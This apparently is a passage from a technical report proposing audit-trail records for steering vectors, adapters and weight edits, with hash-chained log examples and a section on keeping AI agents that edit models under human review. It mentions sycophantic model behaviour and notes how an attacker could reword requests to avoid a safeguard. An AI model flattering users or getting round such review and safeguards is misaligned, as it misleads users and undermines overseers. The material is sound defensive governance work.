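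3. Who approved it, and on what evidence?
4. Where did it come from?
5. What would restore the earlier state?

The investigator should be able to do this without interviewing the people who made the change, because they may have left the company or forgotten the details.

### Existing templates

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) provides the closest existing template. Every entry in its log has the same core fields, which include the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Some entries come from software, such as a training run or a rollout, and others record human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver (a limited exception to the usual rules).

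The template needs some additions for steering vectors, adapters and weight edits. It divides the ways of adapting a model into weight updates and configuration, such as prompts and tools, and steering doesn't fit neatly into either. The core fields include one identifier for the model but none for a modification. A team could put a vector's hash and coefficient in the free-form "details" field, but another team might name those entries differently. Ojewale and colleagues allow for "profiles" that add required fields for a particular use, and the fields proposed below could form such a profile.

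Other templates cover less. DataRobot's history of each deployment shows who replaced a model and when, with a justification "if provided". Such a history could miss a change where an engineer raises a steering coefficient without replacing the model. AWS's *Update audit (governance) information (Studio)* includes a model's approval status, owners and risks. FeatBit's *How to Audit AI Model Changes Before They Reach Everyone*, a software vendor's blog post, suggests a small ledger with a release key, the type of change, a risk class and an owner. The release key is useful because it connects the configuration to the metrics and rollback records.

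The change management guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes setting a baseline for each item, evaluating change requests and trying changes in a test environment. In May 2026, OWASP, a software security group, added an optional record template for model changes to one of its standards. The template covers model changes, behavioural comparisons, drift, renewed approval and evidence of rollback (Hinotoi-agent, 2026, *docs*).

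### What the fields have to capture

Wang and colleagues showed that Astra's weight edit could be rewritten as steering, so one record format should cover steering vectors, adapters and weight edits. Most of the extra detail identifies the modification. Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath (2026) found in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that clearly different vectors can have almost the same effect, so an investigator can't identify a vector from its behaviour. The record needs to include the vector's hash.

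The record also has to define its terms. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) distinguishes the method of intervention, the direction and the strength. It uses "steering vector" for the method, while most other work uses the term for the list of numbers. A form with one field labelled "steering vector" could therefore collect different information from different teams.

Coefficients have the same problem. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) scales the vector to length one, then multiplies it by the coefficient and an average activation length. If that average is 60, a coefficient of 0.2 adds a vector of length 12. A server that treated 0.2 as a plain multiplier would add a vector of length 0.2, 60 times weaker.

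Some vectors should act only on certain inputs, and if a classifier selects those inputs, the record should include the classifier's version. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering every input at a strength of 1.5 or more caused performance to collapse on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Steering only the problems that involved contradictions had no side effects on the same test. The researchers specified which problems those were, but a live service would need a classifier to identify them.

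*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) accounts for side effects by dividing the gain in the target behaviour by the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. A record should keep both numbers as well as the ratio, because a weak vector that does little harm can have the same ratio as a strong one that does a lot.

A plain-language description of the vector would help reviewers, but it should be optional. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a method that generates texts expressing a vector's concept. When a language model used these texts to pick the concept from ten options, the method did as well as the best existing one. However, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that vectors can steer with more than 90% accuracy and still yield incoherent words when decoded with a standard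 tool.

### The proposed record

| Group | Field | Applies to | Finding or failure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hash of the base model | All | An uploader presented a Llama 3 adapter as compatible with Llama 3.1 |
| Identity | Hash of the vector, adapter or changed weights | All | Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath: behaviour doesn't identify a vector |
| Identity | Strength, and how the software scales it | All | Hewitt: one vector, four tasks at four coefficients |
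| Identity | Other active modifications, in order | All | Subbiah and colleagues: traits weaken as more vectors are combined |
| Identity | Precision and serving software | All | An adapter lost most of its benefit on a compressed base |
| Identity | Method, layers, tokens and any condition | Vector | At one multiplier, Ramp got 57% unusable answers with one set of layers and 83% with another |
| Identity | Matrices, rank and scaling rule | Adapter | One setting can make an adapter five times as strong |
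| Identity | Tensors changed, and place in the sequence of edits | Edit | Subtracting an early edit can break a later one |
| Origin | Hash of the source data | All | Vectors made from insecure code caused harmful answers |
| Origin | Method, code version and random seed | All | Nobody can repeat a ROME edit exactly without its random texts |
| Origin | Maker, with the full session log if an AI system did the work | All | Maier could examine Astra's edit because the MIT team released its logs |
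| Origin | Previous revision, and anything trained on its outputs | All | OpenAI's "goblin" habit spread through reused outputs |
| Effect | Intended effect, pass marks and results | All | A vector labelled "caution" may hardly change an agent's decisions |
| Effect | Side effects, including on safety | All | Steering toward self-awareness raised unsafe answers from 4% to 42% |
| Effect | Testers' doubts | All | OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o despite testers' unease |
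| Effect | Whether the edit removes a fact or only hides it | Edit | Shone and Dunlap: most unlearning methods they tested appear to hide facts |
| Approval | Approver, time and manifest hash | All | xAI's servers accepted a prompt that had skipped review |
| Approval | Permitted users and uses, and expiry date | All | An adapter passed its tests and then failed after further training |
| Deployment | When each group of users could first and last reach it | All | *MinT*: loading took almost seven minutes after registration |
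| Deployment | Manifest hash for every request | All | ChatGPT users who chose GPT-5.6 got a smaller model |
| Reversal | Manifest to restore, and where its files are | All | Subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the base |
| Reversal | Revision to block, and caches to clear | All | OpenAI's deployment system reapplied a faulty configuration |

The manifest holds the identity and origin fields, except for the list of later models trained on the modification's outputs. That list grows over time, so it goes with the remaining fields in log entries that include the manifest's hash.

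### A worked example

The company, people and figures in this example are invented. A retailer's customer-service assistant handles about 40,000 conversations a day. It runs on an unmodified open model, and this configuration's manifest has the hash 71aa. The assistant flatters customers, so an engineer proposes a steering vector to stop the flattery.

The engineer writes 80 pairs of replies, one flattering and one plain in each pair. The vector is the average layer 30 activation for the plain replies minus the average for the flattering ones. The new manifest has the hash 9d2c.

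```json
{"time": "2026-11-02T09:10Z", "event": "ChangeProposed",
 "actor": "engineer-12", "manifest": "9d2c", "replaces": "71aa",
 "reason": "too much flattery",
 "base_model": "4b1e", "vector": "e803", "source_data": "0c44",
 "layer": 30, "coefficient": 0.2,
 "scale": "share of mean activation length, 60",
 "pass_marks": "flattery halved, accuracy down 1 point at most",
 "prev": "c2d7", "hash": "18fa"}
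```

The last line links the entries in a chain. "Prev" is the hash of the previous entry, and the software computes "hash" from everything else in the current entry, including "prev". If somebody changes this entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

The team tests several coefficients and, for comparison, a system prompt that asks for less flattery.

| Version | Replies with undeserved praise | Correct answers |
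|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31% | 92.1% |
| Coefficient 0.1 | 19% | 92.0% |
| Coefficient 0.2 | 8% | 91.6% |
| Coefficient 0.3 | 5% | 86.3% |
| System prompt only | 18% | 92.0% |

Only a steering strength of 0.2 meets both pass marks. The drop in accuracy at 0.3 is plausible, since *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian) found that strong steering led to repetition and false statements in summaries. The safety test uses 3,000 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.

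```json
{"time": "2026-11-05T16:40Z", "event": "Evaluation",
 "actor": "test-runner", "manifest": "9d2c", "report": "5be7",
 "flattery": "31% to 8%", "accuracy": "92.1% to 91.6%",
 "unsafe_of_3000": "5 to 4",
 "prev": "18fa", "hash": "7c31"}
```

A reviewer reads the report and notices that few test questions involve a customer who is right to disagree with the assistant. The reviewer approves a limited release and records this concern.

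```json
{"time": "2026-11-06T11:05Z", "event": "Approval",
 "actor": "reviewer-04", "manifest": "9d2c", "evidence": "5be7",
 "scope": "10% of customers", "expires": "2026-11-16T10:00Z",
 "doubt": "few tests where the customer is right to disagree",
 "prev": "7c31", "hash": "b960"}
```

The rollout starts on Monday 9 November. Before applying the vector, the server checks that the approval is for manifest 9d2c and covers 10% of customers. It would reject a larger share. It would also reject a coefficient of 0.3, because a manifest with that coefficient has a different hash.

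```json
{"time": "2026-11-09T10:00Z", "event": "RolloutChanged",
 "actor": "engineer-12", "manifest": "9d2c", "approval": "b960",
 "share": "10%", "restore": "71aa",
 "prev": "b960", "hash": "d45e"}
```

From then on, the server writes a short entry for each request in a separate log:

```json
{"time": "2026-11-10T14:32:07Z", "request": "r-5520417",
 "requested": "support", "manifest": "9d2c"}
```

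On the third day, the support team follows up the reviewer's doubt by reading 200 refund conversations from customers with the vector and 200 from customers without it. The assistant wrongly refused a valid refund in 18 conversations with the vector and five without. Chance would produce a difference this large about once in 100 comparisons, so the team immediately restores the old configuration and investigates afterwards.

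```json
{"time": "2026-11-11T14:05Z", "event": "IncidentOpened",
 "actor": "support-02", "manifest": "9d2c",
 "finding": "valid refunds refused, 18 of 200 against 5 of 200",
 "prev": "d45e", "hash": "02bb"}
{"time": "2026-11-11T14:20Z", "event": "Rollback",
 "actor": "on-call-07", "from": "9d2c", "to": "71aa",
 "blocked": "9d2c", "cache": "cleared for 9d2c",
 "prev": "02bb", "hash": "6ea9"}
{"time": "2026-11-11T14:45Z", "event": "RestorationChecked",
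 "actor": "test-runner", "manifest": "71aa",
 "weights": "hash matches 4b1e", "same_answers": "199 of 200",
 "prev": "6ea9", "hash": "f013"}
```

One of the 200 test answers differs from its stored answer. The team accepts this because two runs of the original configuration also differed on one answer.

### How an investigator would use it

On 20 November a customer complains that the assistant refused a refund on 10 November. The investigator finds the request in the log, sees that manifest 9d2c was running, and compares it with 71aa. Only the steering vector differs. The approval entry records the reviewer, the test report and the doubt. The investigator uses the manifest to find the 80 pairs of replies, and sees from the rollback entry that the company has already restored 71aa.

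The request log also helps staff find other affected customers. It lists 8,714 conversations that used the vector, of which 861 concerned refunds. Staff can read all 861 and should expect to find about 77 wrong refusals. If the log had contained only the name "support", they would have had to search about ten times as many refund conversations.

The investigator then reads the source data and finds a likely cause. In 31 of the 80 pairs, the plain reply disagrees with the customer and the flattering one agrees. The vector may therefore have made the assistant disagree more often as well as flatter less.

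The log alone can't prove that the 31 pairs caused the wrong refusals because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. It does, however, contain what the investigator needs for an experiment. The team can recompute the vector from the other 49 pairs and run both vectors on the same refund questions. If the wrong refusals largely disappear, the 31 pairs were probably responsible. The new vector gets its own manifest and goes through the same tests, with more questions in which the customer is right.

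### Logging overhead

Ojewale and colleagues say their system adds "modest overhead" but give no timings. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured a similar hash-chained log. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as adding an unprotected entry to a list in memory. That is still tiny compared with the tens of milliseconds or more that a language model usually needs to answer.

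The time to record each event rose to 38.9 microseconds in a log of 100,000 events. At that rate, recording a million requests a day would take 39 seconds of processor time. Checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, so checking a year of requests at that volume would take a little over an hour. These times are for a single processor core, and sending entries to a remote store would add to them.

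A large service would also need to keep thousands of servers from waiting to write to the same chain. Each server could keep its own chain and send the latest hash to a central log every minute. An attacker who took over a server could then rewrite at most the last minute of its log undetected.

Tracing data in fine detail takes far more computing resources. *ProvQML* (2026) took 272.8 seconds to train a small model and record its provenance, compared with 54 seconds for a system that only trained the model. One run on a bike-sharing dataset produced 5.2 million provenance records. The trail proposed here needs only a hash of the whole dataset, which identifies the data but can't show how much each example contributed.

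Staff time costs more than computing. In the worked example, somebody had to design the tests, read the report and review 400 conversations. A careful company would do most of this work even without an audit trail, and the log adds a few minutes of writing.

### Privacy

Request logs can contain private details such as health problems and addresses. Answering the five questions doesn't require these details, so the company can keep the conversations in a separate store with stricter access and an earlier deletion date.

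Sometimes an investigator has to prove that a conversation is genuine. Nakrani suggests storing a document's hash in the log instead of its contents. A hash hides long texts better than short ones. If a customer wrote only "Where is order 482113?", anyone with the log could hash that sentence with each of the million possible six-digit numbers in about a second and find the match. The company should combine the text with a secret key before hashing it. If it later has to delete the customer's data from a log that it can't edit, it can destroy the key, which makes the hash useless for guessing the text.

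An audit trail also records what employees do. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for monitoring workers, and recommend recording who reads the logs. A company could reasonably use role numbers in the log, as in the example, and keep the list of names elsewhere.

### Secrecy about methods

A provider that doesn't want competitors to learn how it steers a model can give customers a manifest's hash without the manifest. Customers can then tell when the configuration changed, and an auditor bound by confidentiality can check the details. Ojewale and colleagues propose something similar for companies that share a supply chain, in which each company publishes a few fields that are harmless to disclose and a signed pointer to its private log.

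Safeguards make this harder. Suppose a provider applies a vector only to requests that look like attempts to build a weapon. If the hash in the response changed whenever the vector was active, an attacker could reword a request until it no longer triggered the safeguard. The provider could avoid this with one manifest that describes both the vector and the rule for applying it. The hash would then be the same in every response, and only the private log would record whether the vector was active.

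The objection therefore justifies hiding some details from the public, but not leaving them out of the record. It is also weaker when a safeguard makes answers worse without notice to the user, as Claude Fable 5's original safeguard did, because honest customers then have no other way to explain a bad result.

### Records that exist only on paper

A company can fill in every field of a form without reviewing any changes. Virginia ODGA's *AI Explainability Template*, a form from a state data office, has spaces for the author, the approver and the current version, along with a prewritten statement that all changes go through peer review and approval before deployment. Everyone who uses the form makes that statement by default, whether or not any review took place.

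Enforcing requirements in software helps more than lengthening the forms. Ojewale and colleagues describe a rule that every deployment must have an approval that covers it. If the server enforces such a rule, nobody can release a modification first and complete the paperwork later. *MinT* similarly makes an adapter's files unavailable until their metadata entry exists.

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, so it doesn't solve this problem. Nakrani tested 2,000 logs with edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, and the software detected every altered log. But the system relies on people having recorded events honestly. The company must also give a recent hash to an outsider, or somebody could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

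The best way to check an audit trail is to use it. Once a month, someone outside the team could pick a past request at random, try to answer the five questions about it, and restore the earlier configuration on a test server. If files are missing or the answers take days to find, the company learns this before an incident.

### Changes made by AI agents

Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimise the weights of neural networks directly. If they are right, there could be more changes than people can review. Barry roughly matched Astra's edit of Qwen with a few calculations that took about a minute each. An agent that produced one edit a minute would make 1,440 a day, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take 90 full-time reviewers.

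Most of an agent's edits would be experiments that nobody needs to approve. It can try thousands on a test server while the software records each one automatically, and then submit only the best few. The company should set the daily limit on live changes according to how many its reviewers can examine properly. It should also withhold some test prompts from the agent, as it would from a human author.

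The agent's account should be able to propose a change but not approve it or write to the log directly. A second AI system can help by rejecting bad proposals, although it may miss the same problems as the first, especially if both run on the same model. If a company lets an AI system approve changes, the approval entry should name the system and its exact version, so that an investigator doesn't mistake its decision for a person's.

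Under these limits, a company with a fix for a live attack might have to wait for a reviewer, while a competitor with automatic approval releases its fix at once. Temporary emergency approval reduces this delay. For ordinary improvements, a day's wait seems reasonable, because a faulty edit can affect every customer within minutes and go unnoticed for weeks.

### A minimum version and a fuller one

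A team of three people can't run the same audit system as a company that handles a million requests a day, but both should be able to answer the five questions.

| Part of the trail | Small team | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests | Text files in a Git repository | Signed files in a registry |
| Origin | Source data and code saved with the manifest | Signed attestations from the training system |
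| Tests | A fixed set of prompts, run before release | The full tests for the change's risk tier, and daily checks |
| Approval | A second person accepts the change in Git | The server enforces approvals, with two people for major releases |
| Requests | Manifest hash in the ordinary server log | Hash in a protected log and in each response |
| Log protection | A copy of the repository at another company | Hash chains, with the latest hash published or held by an outside party |
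| Restoration | The original model and every revision, with a written procedure | Automatic rollback and regular drills |

Git, the version-control system most programmers already use, gives a small team much of this at no extra cost. Each saved change includes the hash of the one before, so comparing the history with a copy held elsewhere would show whether someone had rewritten it. Storing every vector and adapter costs little. If the team has time for only one improvement, it should add the manifest hash to its request log, because it can't reconstruct that information later.

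A large provider needs stronger evidence because outsiders have to rely on its word. *Atlas* (2025) demonstrates one approach, in which a separate program runs alongside each step of a training pipeline and records the step's inputs and outputs in a signed manifest. A protected area of an Intel processor supplies evidence of what software ran, and a log based on Sigstore's public one makes later changes detectable. The system is a proof of concept for pipelines, so a provider would have to extend it to its live servers, where an engineer can attach a steering vector without running a pipeline.
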